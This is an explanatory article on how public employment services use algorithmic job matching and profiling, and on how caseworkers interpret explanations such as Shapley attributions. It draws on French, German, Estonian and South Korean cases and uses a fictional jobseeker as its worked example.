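# Explanation and trust in AI-assisted public employment services: how caseworkers judge algorithmic job recommendations

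## What does a caseworker decide, and where does software come in?

A public employment service is the state agency that helps unemployed people find work and employers find staff. In many countries it also administers unemployment benefit. Examples include France Travail, Germany's Federal Employment Agency and South Korea's Employment Centres. The employee who advises an unemployed person, or jobseeker, is called a caseworker. Agencies and researchers also use the terms counsellor, consultant, case manager and job mediator.

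Half of the employment services in OECD countries used artificial intelligence by 2024, according to the OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services*, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies. Other tools predict how long a person will stay unemployed. A caseworker usually makes the final decision, so she needs to be able to tell good output from bad. An explanation, meaning information about why the system produced a particular output, is supposed to help her do that. Although these tools are widely used, it is still unclear whether explanations help.

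Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* that a public employment service, unlike a private recruitment agency, has a public mandate. It works under law and democratic oversight, and it has to support equality and inclusion as well as fill posts. A recruiter can turn away a candidate who looks hard to place, but helping that person is a central part of a caseworker's job.

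### From registration to referral

Public employment services work in roughly the same order in most countries. The jobseeker registers, the service assesses how much help the person needs, the caseworker and jobseeker agree on a plan, and the jobseeker then moves on to vacancies, courses and follow-up meetings. Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in PES*, surveyed 32 European services between April and June 2025 and found that registration was fully digital in five, including the French and Dutch services. Planning remains more personal, with eight services, including Germany's, still drawing up the jobseeker's action plan entirely in person.

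The caseworker's most visible decision is which vacancies to put forward. A referral can be a suggestion, or it can be an instruction that the jobseeker ignores at the risk of losing benefit. The caseworker also has a say in how often someone comes in for a meeting and whether they go on a training course, which costs public money and may take them out of the job search for months. If a jobseeker misses appointments or refuses a suitable job, the caseworker may report it, which can lead to a sanction in the form of a cut or pause in benefit. Countries differ a good deal in who decides whether to impose the sanction.

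Discretion is a caseworker's freedom to use her own judgement within the rules. Bauer and colleagues draw on research that treats caseworkers as "street-level bureaucrats", front-line officials whose daily choices shape how a policy works in practice. A single judgement can matter a lot. In Germany, the caseworker has to class a jobseeker as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market after a one-hour interview.

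Staff at South Korea's employment centres could not spend an hour on each case. When the labour ministry published a reform plan on 20 August 2026, the Seoul daily 경향신문 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) reported official figures of about 4,900 staff in 102 centres serving more than 2 million users a year. That is over 400 users per employee, including employees who do no counselling. The ministry also gave an average of 71.7 benefit checks per person per day. *노동부 고용센터, AI에 행정 맡기고 상담은 사람이*, in the daily 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo), specifies that this average is for staff who handle unemployment benefit. In an eight-hour day, it leaves them under seven minutes per check.

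European services have a milder version of the same problem. Of the 32 that Jalvingh and colleagues surveyed, 24 named limited staff as a current challenge, 23 named larger caseloads, and 20 had fewer staff than two years earlier. The argument for software is therefore largely that it saves time. The same shortage limits how much an explanation can help, because a caseworker with seven minutes will not read a page of reasons.

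### One jobseeker, two kinds of software

Marta, a fictional jobseeker, is 52 and ran the night shift in a warehouse for eleven years until it closed. She has a bad back, a forklift licence and no car.

Profiling means predicting a jobseeker's chance of finding work, or how long they are likely to be unemployed, usually to allocate support. Some services use fixed rules about age or schooling, and Germany relies on the caseworker's interview, but the contested tools use statistical models. A model compares Marta's age, education, work history and perhaps her health with those of past jobseekers. It then estimates her chance of finding work in general, such as 20% within six months, but not her chance of getting any particular job.

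What happens next depends on where Marta lives. Austria's AMAS model, as Bauer and colleagues describe it, sorted people into three groups and gave most resources to the middle one, with a chance between 25% and 66%, on the theory that support does most good there. At 20%, Marta would fall just below that group and could miss out on a training place. Being a woman, being over 50 and having a health problem each lowered the score. In the Netherlands, the same forecast could get her an early appointment. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of advice to Bulgaria's employment agency, describes how Dutch jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment get an early face-to-face interview, while the rest use online services and see a counsellor only if they are still unemployed after six months. Sweden also directs extra help to the people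 at highest risk.

Job matching means ranking vacancies for a jobseeker, or candidates for a vacancy. According to the OECD, South Korea's tool, The Work, uses job dictionaries to compare the competences in a jobseeker's profile with the requirements in a job description. It also uses click data to recommend vacancies similar to those the jobseeker has already viewed. Suppose Marta lists stock control among her skills and has been opening adverts for office work. The tool might recommend a dispatcher's post at a haulage firm, a stock controller's post at a hospital, and a night picker's post at a depot 40 kilometres away. Either she or her caseworker can filter the list by wage or location. The caseworker opens the depot advert, sees heavy lifting and a 4 a.m. start, and rules it out. They spend the rest of the meeting on the dispatcher's post.

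The caseworker can't check the 20% in the same way, because she has no advert to compare it with. Even the outcome is weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. If Marta finds work in four months, she may have been one of the 20 in 100 expected to, or her score may have got her a training course that helped. Marta can say she doesn't want to be a dispatcher, but it is hard to see how she could dispute a percentage.

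### Why most of the evidence concerns profiling

Matching is the more common use of AI, yet most research on caseworkers and algorithms concerns profiling. There are two likely reasons.

Job matching often bypasses the caseworker. The Dutch service told Jalvingh and colleagues that the vast majority of its matching happens through self-service on an online portal. By contrast, a caseworker usually sees a profile and has to approve it.

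The other is that profiling tools have failed publicly. Poland dropped its model in 2019 after criticism over privacy, inequality and opaque decisions. In Switzerland, Finland and South Korea, the obstacle was that staff did not accept the tools. Such failures attract more research than self-service job lists that draw no complaints.

The profiling evidence about office conditions probably applies to job matching too, since lack of time, out-of-date records, worry about losing discretion and uncertainty over who takes the blame will be there whatever the software produces. The findings on how well caseworkers spot errors may not, because a suggested vacancy gives caseworkers something to check and someone to discuss it with, and a risk score mostly doesn't.

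That advantage has limits, though. The caseworker can check the three vacancies on the screen, but not the one the system ranked two-hundredth, which might have been the best. Some match scores also include a forecast about the jobseeker. A German prototype, for instance, estimates how likely the employer is to hire that person. A ranking that uses such a forecast has some of the same problems as profiling.

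Studies of private recruiters have roughly the opposite weakness. The output is much like a job match, but the user works for the employer and chooses among candidates, whereas a caseworker looks for a job for one jobseeker.

### What agencies were using in 2025 and 2026

Nineteen of the 32 European services told Jalvingh and colleagues that they use AI. That count includes career-guidance chatbots and programs that extract skills from job adverts, so it doesn't mean that caseworkers in all nineteen countries see ranked vacancies. The division of labour between caseworkers and software also varies a lot.

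In Norway a computer suggests a category for each jobseeker, and a counsellor must assess and confirm it before it takes effect. The Norwegian service says that it does not match jobseekers to vacancies. The Dutch service profiles people digitally, but the counsellor may adjust the profile during a conversation. When the Slovenian service looks for candidates for an employer, it runs a matching engine first, and a trained adviser then completes the matching by hand. In Finland a skills-based algorithm matches people with openings on a public website. A separate Finnish AI service, due in 2027, will assess how much support a jobseeker needs.

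France has gone further than most countries in building tools for counsellors. The OECD describes Mon Assistant Personnel ("my personal assistant"), which analyses a jobseeker's CV and recommends job openings and forms of support. France Travail is also deploying generative AI for its counsellors, according to the OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*. Greece is at an earlier stage. It has a chatbot in service and is developing a matching tool.

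South Korea has the most ambitious plans. Kim (2026), in *South Korea to deploy AI tools on job platform to help workers*, reported that three new services entered a pilot at the end of June and were due to launch fully in August. One shows jobseekers their odds of getting into a chosen occupation and suggests training or certificates that would improve them, so it falls somewhere between profiling and matching. Another advises employers on their chances of filling a post. The third, the only one for centre staff, checks job adverts for illegal content such as age discrimination or pay below the minimum wage.

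The August plan goes beyond this. Software will use questionnaire answers and career records to sort jobseekers into two groups. The "self-directed" group will look for work with AI help and need not visit a centre, while people in the "intensive support" group will each get a case manager. This amounts to profiling, and the country's caseworkers have already turned down one profiling tool. A pilot in the city of Daejeon began in May with 152 people and put 110 of them in the self-directed group. Average face-to-face counselling time per person rose from 18 minutes to 73.8, 경향신문 reported, and 86.8% of the 106 participants who answered a survey rated the pilot positively. Sustaining that increase in counselling time in a national rollout would be a real achievement, but a satisfaction survey cannot show whether the right 42 people got case managers.

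Experts raised that worry at a forum in Seoul in July, which 아시아투데이 (Asia Today) covered in *실업급여 처리에 갇힌 고용센터…AI·상담 중심으로 개편*. They argued that questionnaires and administrative data are a poor guide to how much somebody wants to work, and that applications made through private job sites may never show up in public records. They wanted counsellors to keep the final decision on the sorting and jobseekers to be able to appeal.

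### 172,000 hires, and what they leave open

In March 2026 the South Korean ministry also announced that 172,000 people had found work in 2025 after using its AI matching service, 66% more than the year before. 경향신문 noted that this total includes people who took a job other than one the system recommended. About 12% of the total, or 21,000 people, applied for a job the system recommended and got that job.

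The business daily 아시아경제 (Asia Economy), in *AI 일자리 뺏기만 하지 않네"…매칭 통한 취업자 1년새 66% '껑충'* (2026), treated the smaller figure as a direct indicator of how accurate the recommendations are. That figure was 11,607 in 2023 and 13,156 in 2024, then jumped to 21,000. The jump might reflect better recommendations, but it might also mean that more people used the service.

The deeper problem is that nobody knows what the 21,000 would have done without the tool. Some would have found the same advert through an ordinary search, and others would have taken a different job the same month. To learn what the tool added, the ministry would need a comparison group of similar jobseekers who did not get the recommendations, ideally chosen by lottery. Instead, it compared users with non-users. Users applied across 11.5 occupations on average, against 3.3 for non-users. Users who found work earned 2.53 million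 won a month, against 2.487 million for non-users who did, a difference of under 2%. But people chose whether to use the service, so users may have been keener jobseekers from the start. These figures support the recommendation in Lauringson's OECD chapter, *Digital employment services in Korea*, that the country set up systematic evaluation of its digital tools.

The counts are also silent on caseworkers. A hire through the website may involve no counsellor at all.

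### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

To find out what caseworkers make of a tool, researchers can ask them or watch them, and the two methods measure different things.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will serve one's purpose, and researchers measure it with questionnaires and interviews. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output. The two can differ, so measuring only trust can give a wrong picture of how caseworkers use a system. Suppose Marta's caseworker praises the matching tool in the staff survey but doesn't open it on the day of Marta's appointment, because a haulage firm rang that morning asking for a dispatcher and the caseworker already knows whom to send. She trusts the tool but doesn't rely on it that day. Conversely, if an office demands a written justification for every override (a decision that departs from the system's output), a sceptical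 caseworker may follow the tool to avoid the paperwork.

Appropriate reliance means following the software's output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, so more reliance is not always better. Following wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting correct output is called underreliance.

In a made-up example, a tool suggests ten vacancies, of which seven suit the jobseeker and three don't. One caseworker forwards all ten and makes three mistakes, all of them overreliance. Her colleague forwards only seven, which matches the tool's 70% accuracy, but five of those are suitable and two aren't. He has made four mistakes, because he also rejected two suitable vacancies, so he has done slightly worse than she has despite seeming more careful. An explanation is useful if it helps him pick the right seven, and a study can detect that only if the researchers know which suggestions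 were good.

It is hard to say whether a job match is good because there is more than one standard for judging it. The dispatcher job might count as a good suggestion because the firm would hire Marta, because she would still be there a year later, or because she wants it. A suggestion can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a caseworker who accepts it may look overreliant by one and sensible by another.

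## How is a job recommendation computed, and what can an explanation show?

Every matching program has one of these standards built in, because it needs a number to sort vacancies by. That number might measure how well an advert fits a jobseeker's profile, how likely the employer is to hire her, or how much she stands to gain from applying. An explanation can only account for the number the program computed, so even a perfectly accurate one won't correct a ranking based on the wrong standard.

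### Matching by rules

In the simplest design, the program compares the requirements in the employer's advert, such as skills, a diploma or a licence, with the jobseeker's profile. It also compares the hours, wage and distance the jobseeker wants with those of the job. Germany's Federal Employment Agency currently matches people and vacancies in this two-sided way.

France Travail uses a similar method. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) list its weights in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, a study they ran with the French service. The program gives each criterion a sub-score from 0 (no fit) to 1 (full fit), multiplies each sub-score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Occupation and skills have a weight of 0.332 each, distance has 0.1 and the wage has 0.066. Diploma, working hours, driving licence, languages and experience have 0.033 each, and the type and length of the contract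 have 0.003.

Suppose Marta's profile lists "warehouse work" as her occupation. The night picker's post at the depot scores about 0.90 because it fits on everything except distance, and the formula doesn't account for a bad back. She and her caseworker spent most of the meeting on the dispatcher's post, but it scores 0.50 because her occupation doesn't match and she has entered only two of the four skills in the advert.

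The score depends largely on what jobseekers and employers enter. Marta drew up rosters and dealt with drivers for eleven years, but she never thought of those as skills. If she adds them, all four skills in the advert match and her score rises to 0.67. If she also lists dispatching as an occupation she would accept, it rises to almost 1. Employers can lower scores by listing too many skills. If the haulage firm lists ten skills instead of four, and Marta has only the original four, her score falls by 0.20 although the job is the same.

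Strict rules can also leave some jobseekers without any recommendations. France Travail's own version of the score excludes some vacancies outright, for instance when they are in the wrong place. When Bied and colleagues tried it on one group of jobseekers in 2023, 15.4% got no recommendations and 49% got fewer than the intended ten.

The researchers also compared the rules' recommendations with the jobs people took. Of the jobseekers who found work in a given week, only about 5% took a job that was among the rules' top 100 vacancies. Using the same information with weights chosen to predict hiring raised that share, but it stayed below 20%. A neural network that used more information reached about 57.5%. The jobs people took are not necessarily the best ones they could have had, but a list of 100 vacancies that rarely includes them is of little use.

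The weights in the official formula don't match jobseekers' priorities very well. In a week of 2019 data on transport and logistics, distance mattered about as much as occupation in people's decisions to apply, but the formula gives occupation more than three times the weight of distance.

A big advantage of rules is that they need no separate explanation. Marta's caseworker can see that the dispatcher's post lost 0.33 on occupation and 0.17 on skills, ask Marta about both, and correct the profile immediately.

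### Learning from past careers

The German agency's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) is working on a different approach. According to IAB's *Machine Learning for Labor Market Matching*, the project began in October 2019 and runs until September 2027. The prototype draws on what happened to similar people in the past instead of comparing an advert with a profile.

Mühlbauer and Weber (2022), in *Machine Learning for Labour Market Matching*, used German administrative records of people's careers to estimate the probability that a jobseeker finds work in a particular occupational field. They later added forecasts of two aspects of job quality, the wage and job stability. The slides for *Predicting Individual Job Match Quality* (2023) define job stability as the probability of long-term employment after starting a new job.

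Mühlbauer and Weber (2024), in *Predicting Job Match Quality*, made these forecasts with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier trees. It predicted more accurately than standard regression. The researchers then combined the quality forecasts with the hiring probability to give each jobseeker a ranked list.

A made-up example shows how forecasting whether a job will last can change the ranking. Suppose Marta has a 0.30 chance of finding warehouse work and a 0.20 chance of finding work in a freight office. A program that sorts by those chances alone puts warehouse work first. If 40% of such warehouse jobs last and 70% of such office jobs do, multiplying the figures gives her a 0.12 chance of a lasting warehouse job and a 0.14 chance of a lasting office job, so freight office work now comes first.

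The forecast is for an occupational field rather than a specific vacancy, so an explanation of it can show the caseworker why freight offices might suit Marta but not why a particular haulage firm would. Forecasts based on past careers may also steer jobseekers back to familiar work, whereas Mühlbauer and Weber hope that the tool will help them widen their search. Marta, for example, has spent eleven years in a warehouse and resembles many people who returned to warehouse work.

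Accuracy on old records doesn't show that the tool helps. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, warn that better predictions on a platform's own data don't prove better hiring. Bauer and colleagues have interviewed caseworkers about the prototype, but interviews can't show whether its lists lead to better jobs.

### Why the target matters

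Suppose a jobseeker has a 0.30 chance of being hired for job X and a 0.10 chance for job Y. On a scale of how much better off each job would make her, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 4. A program that ranks by hiring chance puts X first. A program that ranks by expected value, which is chance multiplied by worth, puts Y first, because Y scores 0.40 and X scores 0.30.

Both programs could have the same information and make no prediction errors. An explanation of the first ranking would correctly show that X is the easier job to get. The caseworker couldn't learn from it that Y is the better bet unless it also showed what each job was worth.

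Y could easily lose its lead, though. If Y is really worth 3 to Marta, the two jobs tie, and if it is worth less, X ranks higher. An agency can estimate hiring chances from its records, but it has no record of what a job is worth to her, so it has to guess from the wage, her stated wishes or her behaviour on the website.

Zhao and Wei point out that clicks and applications reflect what people are qualified for and what the website happened to show them, as well as what they want. Marta may have opened the depot advert because it was at the top of the page. An application is stronger evidence than a click, but it shows only that the job seemed worth applying for, not how much she wanted it. If she applies for both the dispatcher's post and the hospital post, the records look the same, even if she would much rather have one of them. Economists call this gap between what people do and what would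 benefit them most the inversion problem.

Bied and colleagues built a model of job search to deal with it. In the model, Marta applies when a job looks good enough to justify the effort and the risk of rejection, so a long shot has to offer more than a safe bet. The value of showing her a vacancy is then:

value = chance of getting hired if she applies × chance that she applies × average gain when she applies

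The gain is relative to staying unemployed and continuing to search. Under the researchers' assumptions, the third factor depends only on how likely the jobseeker is to apply. It is about 1.003 if that likelihood is 0.5% and about 1.39 if it is 50%. Jobseekers apply for well under 1% of the vacancies they are shown, so in practice the third factor barely changes the order, and a program can get close to the best ranking by multiplying the first two.

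### The French experiments

Bied and colleagues started with two systems. One was a slightly simplified version of the French rule score, which they treat as a measure of what a jobseeker wants. The other was a neural network trained on tens of thousands of past hires to score the job a person took above other jobs. They treat its score as a measure of what the jobseeker can get.

The hiring model and the rules ranked 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics very differently. The model's top-ranked vacancy for a jobseeker came 2,027th on average in the rules' ranking, and the rules' top-ranked vacancy came 4,403rd on average in the model's.

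In March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 agreed to take part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five methods, assigned at random. The methods were the rule score, the hiring model, and three mixtures of the two. Participants gave each of the first two vacancies a rating out of 10. The average rating was 4.2 for the rule score's vacancies and about 0.24 higher for the half-and-half mixture's. Jobseekers clicked on 4.2% of the rule score's vacancies, and the click rate was 0.64 percentage points higher for the half-and-half mixture.

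The mixture clearly beat the rules. The researchers conclude that it also beat the pure hiring model, but its lead there was only 0.18 percentage points in clicks, well within the margin of error. The experiment produced only three hires, too few to show which method gets people into work.

In a second experiment in June 2023, 30,973 of the 150,000 people invited took part. The experiment added a model that predicts applications, and a combined model that predicts hires using the jobseeker's stated preferences and predicted applications as extra inputs. The last column of the table shows the results of the value formula, scaled so that the best list the researchers' model could construct scores 100%.

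| Method | Average rating out of 10 | Extra applications per 1,000 recommendations, compared with the rule score | Estimated value, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule score | 4.9 | – | 24% |
| Hiring model (neural network) | 5.2 | 0.9, not statistically significant | 63% |
| Hiring model (XGBoost) | 5.3 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Half combined model, half rule score | 5.5 | 2.2 | 73% |
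| Combined model | 5.6 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Application model | 5.7 | 3.8 | 83% |

The combined model and the application model roughly doubled applications compared with the rule score. Because the lists were assigned at random, this is good evidence that jobseekers preferred the two models' lists.

The estimates of hiring chances in the last column are less certain because they are based on very few hires. Every method led to fewer than two hires per 10,000 recommendations, or a few dozen at most across the whole experiment. The combined model's score was also the only system score that clearly helped to predict those hires, so the estimates favour that model, which ranked first. I would not give much weight to the difference between 91% and 83%.

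 The gap is too small for that.

Neither experiment had a control group without recommendations, so the results don't show whether any of these lists got people into work sooner. The model also doesn't account for competition. If a program sends the same attractive vacancy to hundreds of people, each person's chance of getting the job falls. No caseworker took part, so the findings concern jobseekers choosing for themselves from an email.

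The researchers also varied what jobseekers saw beside the vacancies. In 2022, participants who saw star ratings for fit and hiring chance rated the rule score's vacancies 0.28 points lower, perhaps because the stars showed how slim the chances of being hired were. In 2023, some participants saw scores or one of two versions of an explanation. All nine lists with added information got slightly higher ratings than the same lists without it, but their click rates were 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points lower. Applications showed no clear pattern.

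Bied and colleagues tested each list only against the rule score, so that comparison comes from setting their published figures side by side. The extra information may have let people dismiss unsuitable jobs without opening them. It may also have put them off good ones, and click counts don't show whether the jobs they skipped were suitable.

### Dividing up the score

The French neural network turns each jobseeker and each vacancy into a list of 872 numbers and computes a score from the two lists. People can't read this computation item by item, so a feature attribution gives each input, such as skills or commute, a share of the final score.

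A common way to work out the shares is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide winnings among people who had earned them together. Here the inputs take the place of the people. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that group. v(S) is the score when the program uses only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in score from adding input i to the group. The sum covers every such group, and the fraction makes the result an average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

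Suppose a model scores the dispatcher's post for Marta using two inputs, her skills and her commute. The base score, without either input, is 0.10. The score is 0.30 with her skills alone, 0.12 with her commute alone, and 0.40 with both.

Skills add 0.20 if they come first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.28 if they come second (from 0.12 to 0.40), for an average of 0.24. The commute adds 0.02 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, for an average of 0.06. The two averages add up to 0.30, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40.

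In this example, a short commute adds 0.02 for someone without the skills and 0.10 for someone with them. The Shapley method splits the extra 0.08 equally between skills and commute, which gives the commute a share of 0.06, although it doesn't add that amount in either case. A caseworker who sees "commute: 0.06" can't tell that the short commute matters mainly because Marta can do the job.

The base score also depends on whom Marta is compared with. To compute a score "without" her skills, the software has to replace them with something else, such as the skills of an average jobseeker. Using the skills of an average warehouse worker instead would change the shares, even though Marta and the model stayed the same.

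These difficulties don't arise with the French rule score, because each criterion adds its own points regardless of the others. A criterion's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between Marta's sub-score and the average sub-score. Models that learn combinations of criteria predict better, but they bring these difficulties. Only experiments with counsellors can show whether such a breakdown helps them make better decisions.

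### Two other ways to explain the same match

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose the program recommends jobs that score at least 0.35, and the dispatcher job scores 0.40. With an average commute instead of a short one, it would score 0.30, so the explanation could read, "With an average commute, this job would not be on the list."

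The caseworker can check this explanation. If the bus route has closed, she knows that the recommendation no longer holds. But one result usually has several true counterfactuals. Without Marta's skills, the score would be 0.12, which would also take the job off the list. Someone has to decide which change to show, and a change that Marta can make is more useful to her than one she can't, such as "If you were 35", even if both are accurate.

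A written explanation gives the reasons in ordinary sentences: "This job suits Marta mainly because she has the stock-control and rostering skills in the advert. The short bus journey also helps." A caseworker can understand this in seconds and repeat it to Marta. But it leaves out the numbers, so the caseworker can't tell whether 0.40 is a high score.

A simple template might produce the sentences from the two Shapley shares, in which case the text is as accurate as the shares. A language model might instead generate a plausible case for the match from the advert and the profile, without using the score. It might cite Marta's forklift licence as a strength when the licence had no effect on the ranking. The two texts could look equally convincing.

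### Accurate explanations of what?

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. One way to test it is to change an input and run the model again. If an explanation lists the forklift licence as decisive but deleting the licence leaves the score at 0.40, the explanation has low fidelity.

Simplifying a model can also lower fidelity. Considered separately, Marta's skills add 0.20 and her commute adds 0.02. Adding those to the base gives 0.32, but the model gives 0.40 because it includes a bonus for the combination. Exact Shapley values avoid this error, but the computation they require grows quickly with the number of inputs. Thirty inputs make more than a billion possible groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these groups or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

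An explanation can have high fidelity even when the recommendation is bad. If Marta's profile wrongly lists a lorry licence, a faithful explanation will show that the model used it, so her caseworker can spot the mistake. An explanation that mentioned only her "relevant experience" would sound better but hide the mistake.

Even a faithful attribution shows only how the model used an input, not whether that input helps people find work, because the model has learned only correlations. For example, people with forklift licences may find warehouse jobs quickly because most of them already have warehouse experience. A caseworker who sees that the licence contributed a large share of the recommendation score might pay for another jobseeker to take the licence course, then find that employers still want the experience.

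In French data on jobseekers in transport and logistics, Bied and colleagues estimated that people who clicked on a vacancy were less likely to apply if it fit their experience better, a result they call unexpected. An attribution based on that pattern could faithfully show a better fit with experience as a negative factor, but that would not mean caseworkers should send people to jobs they have no experience of.

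A counterfactual has the same limit. "With this certificate, the score would be 0.50" is a statement only about the program. Finding out whether the certificate would impress the haulage firm would take a trial or a careful comparison of similar people with and without it.

### How an explanation can hide discrimination

Unlike the rule score, the French hiring model uses age, sex and children among its inputs. These inputs do not by themselves prove that the model's rankings are unfair, but an explanation that covers only skills and commute would omit them.

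Suppose a model takes 0.10 off the score of anyone over 50. Marta now gets 0.30 for the dispatcher's post, while a 35-year-old with the same skills and commute gets 0.40. If the screen shows only the reasons in favour of a match, both get the same explanation: 0.24 for skills and 0.06 for commute. Every number shown is correct, but Marta's caseworker cannot tell that her age pushed the job down the list, perhaps below vacancies that suit her less.

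The agency could delete age from the model, but other inputs can act as proxies, meaning that they carry much of the same information. Examples are the year of Marta's last qualification and the length of her work history. If five such inputs each lower the score by 0.02, together they restore the full 0.10 penalty that age carried. Each effect is too small to appear among the main reasons, and a caseworker who did see "qualification from 1992" would probably think it was about Marta's training rather than her age.

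The choice of base score can also hide a gap. Suppose the average score for a job is 0.10 among all jobseekers but 0.04 among women over 50. An explanation that compares Marta with other women over 50 starts from 0.04, so it does not show the difference of 0.06. It attributes almost none of her score to her age and sex, because everyone in the comparison group is also a woman over 50.

A caseworker who sees one jobseeker at a time can't easily see whether recommendations differ between groups. The agency has to compare the recommendations that similarly qualified people in different groups receive. It can still miss a problem if it checks one characteristic at a time. For example, good office jobs might appear in the top ten recommendations for 40% of younger women and older men, but for only 20% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 30% for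 women, men, younger people and older people, so the agency would find no difference by checking sex and age separately.

Intersectional fairness means fairness across combinations of personal characteristics. The IAB discussion paper *Distributional Intersectional Fairness in AI-Supported Job Matching* (Mühlbauer, Ziethmann and Weber, 2026) covers this topic, including amplification, trade-offs and residual risk.

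Ranked lists tend to amplify small differences between groups because they have a cut-off. If older women score 0.19 for a field of work and everyone else scores 0.21, a program that shows only fields above 0.20 will hide those jobs from older women and show them to everyone else, though the gap is only 0.02. Raising the older women's scores would fix that, but on a list of fixed length another field would have to drop off. If employers hire older women less often, raising the scores could also lead to more rejections for them.

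Some risk of bias is likely to remain after any correction. A model whose rankings are fair to older women on average may still be unfair to older women with foreign diplomas. The agency can check that group too, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare, and eventually the agency cannot tell whether a difference in rankings is due to bias or chance.

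## What do caseworkers want an explanation to tell them?

A caseworker has to decide what to do with one list of recommendations at a time, whereas an agency can check thousands of recommendations for bias. Few researchers have asked caseworkers what they would need to know about that list. The closest evidence on job matching comes from interviews that Bauer and colleagues held in Germany while the matching prototype was still being developed.

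### Two invented careers and ten suggestions

The interviewees came from several parts of the German agency, including short-term and long-term unemployment, career advice, rehabilitation and the service for employers. The researchers asked them about current matching, then about AI in general, and then showed them two fictional careers, each with the model's top five jobs.

The caseworkers generally found the higher-ranked suggestions plausible and practical. They thought such lists could also help with retraining decisions and with advising people who want to change career. They were much less happy with their current system, which they said is too strict, needs a lot of manual input and produces few recommendations. Some of their enthusiasm for the prototype may come from frustration with the current one.

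Plausibility is a weak test of a recommendation, because a job looks plausible when it resembles what the caseworker would have suggested anyway. Nobody will object if the model proposes warehouse work for Marta, but her caseworker will want a reason if it proposes a freight office, which is the kind of less obvious suggestion the developers hope for. Because the careers were fictional, the caseworkers also couldn't ask the jobseeker or check how a recommendation turned out. Bauer and colleagues don't report what the caseworkers thought of the jobs lower down the lists, which they might have doubted more.

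The examples contained no regional data, and the caseworkers said that a real tool would have to account for the local labour market. Suppose freight-office work ranks first for Marta on national figures, but her district has two haulage firms and neither is hiring. The ranking may describe people like her correctly and still be useless to her this month. A feature attribution wouldn't reveal the problem, because it divides the score only among the inputs the model has.

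A caseworker therefore needs to know what the model left out as well as what it used. The German prototype will always leave out a good deal. Bauer and colleagues point out that caseworkers learn things in interviews that never reach the records, and that data protection law keeps some variables out of the model even if they would improve its predictions. The screen could show an omission in one line that takes two seconds to read, such as "This ranking does not consider local vacancies".

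The interviewees also wanted to know where the suggestions come from and what happens inside the "black box". They thought a proper introduction would help win over sceptical colleagues, who might otherwise suspect that the program picks jobs arbitrarily. Bauer and colleagues conclude that caseworkers should get background information on how the model works and how it handles factors that could lead to discrimination.

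An agency could answer those questions about the system as a whole once, in a training session. The answers wouldn't explain to a caseworker why the system ranked freight offices above warehouses for Marta. We learn little from the interviews about that kind of explanation because the researchers hadn't built any yet, and the caseworkers saw lists of jobs without reasons.

The caseworkers did have a clear view of what jobseekers should be told. A jobseeker might take a computer's suggestion for an order or dismiss it as irrelevant, so the caseworkers wanted to tell them it was not binding and go through it with them. Bauer and colleagues want to design the explanations for both caseworkers and jobseekers, so that the caseworker can ask "Does this suggestion make sense to you?" and the jobseeker knows enough to answer.

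These findings are useful for design, but they are weak evidence. The paper does not report how many caseworkers were interviewed. None of them had used the tool, so they were guessing when they said it would get people into lasting work faster.

### An Estonian tool in daily use

Caseworkers in Estonia already have a tool called OTT (short for *Otsustustugi*, "decision support"), although it profiles jobseekers rather than matching them to jobs. For *Explaining It Your Way*, Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024) spent a day with five OTT users to find out what was wrong with the tool and what a better version would look like.

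The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund, which runs the country's employment service, has used OTT since 2020. The tool estimates a person's chance of finding a job within 180 days and lists the factors that raised or lowered the estimate. It also predicts the person's chance of becoming unemployed again. It uses roughly 60 inputs, including education, language skills, region, driving licence and recent spells of unemployment, and draws on five years of the agency's records.

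OTT is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of past cases. One tree might split people first by whether they have a driving licence and then by where they live, while another starts with education. The program combines the results of all the trees. A person could follow any one tree by hand, but the whole forest has no single path that a caseworker could read out to a client.

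Employment consultants use the result when they decide how to distribute case managers' time. Case managers use it in individual meetings to choose measures such as a language course or driving lessons.

Two consultants and three case managers came to the workshop at the University of Tartu. All five were women between 32 and 49, from the same department, with three to five years in the job. They began by inventing a typical colleague and mapping her day. She works from eight to four and sees six to eight clients. After each meeting she sends the client an updated action plan, which sets out what the client will do next. OTT is built into the software she uses to write the plan.

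Then they listed her problems. Some had nothing to do with explanations: too much scrolling, a CV that was hard to reach, and missing information from the employer register. But they also found OTT's criteria difficult to understand and had no way to add what they knew about a client. The two groups worked separately, and each had to pick one problem to solve. Both picked the problem that users did not know how to interpret what OTT showed them.

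### Three kinds of question

The researchers collected the questions participants wanted to ask OTT and sorted them using a classification by Liao and colleagues, which groups the questions people ask about an AI system so that designers can choose a suitable explanation for each. The participants' questions fit into three of its categories.

| Category | What the participants asked | What the researchers concluded they needed |
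|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my client's chance low? Why are the top ten factors relevant? Why does this factor affect finding a job? | Reasons for the prediction |
| How to be that | How could my client improve the prediction? Where does the client have the most room to improve? | Suggestions |
| How (global) | How does OTT work? How should I interpret the output? | In-house courses |

A feature attribution can answer most of the "why" questions, but it can't explain why a factor affects someone's chances of finding a job, because OTT has learned only correlations.

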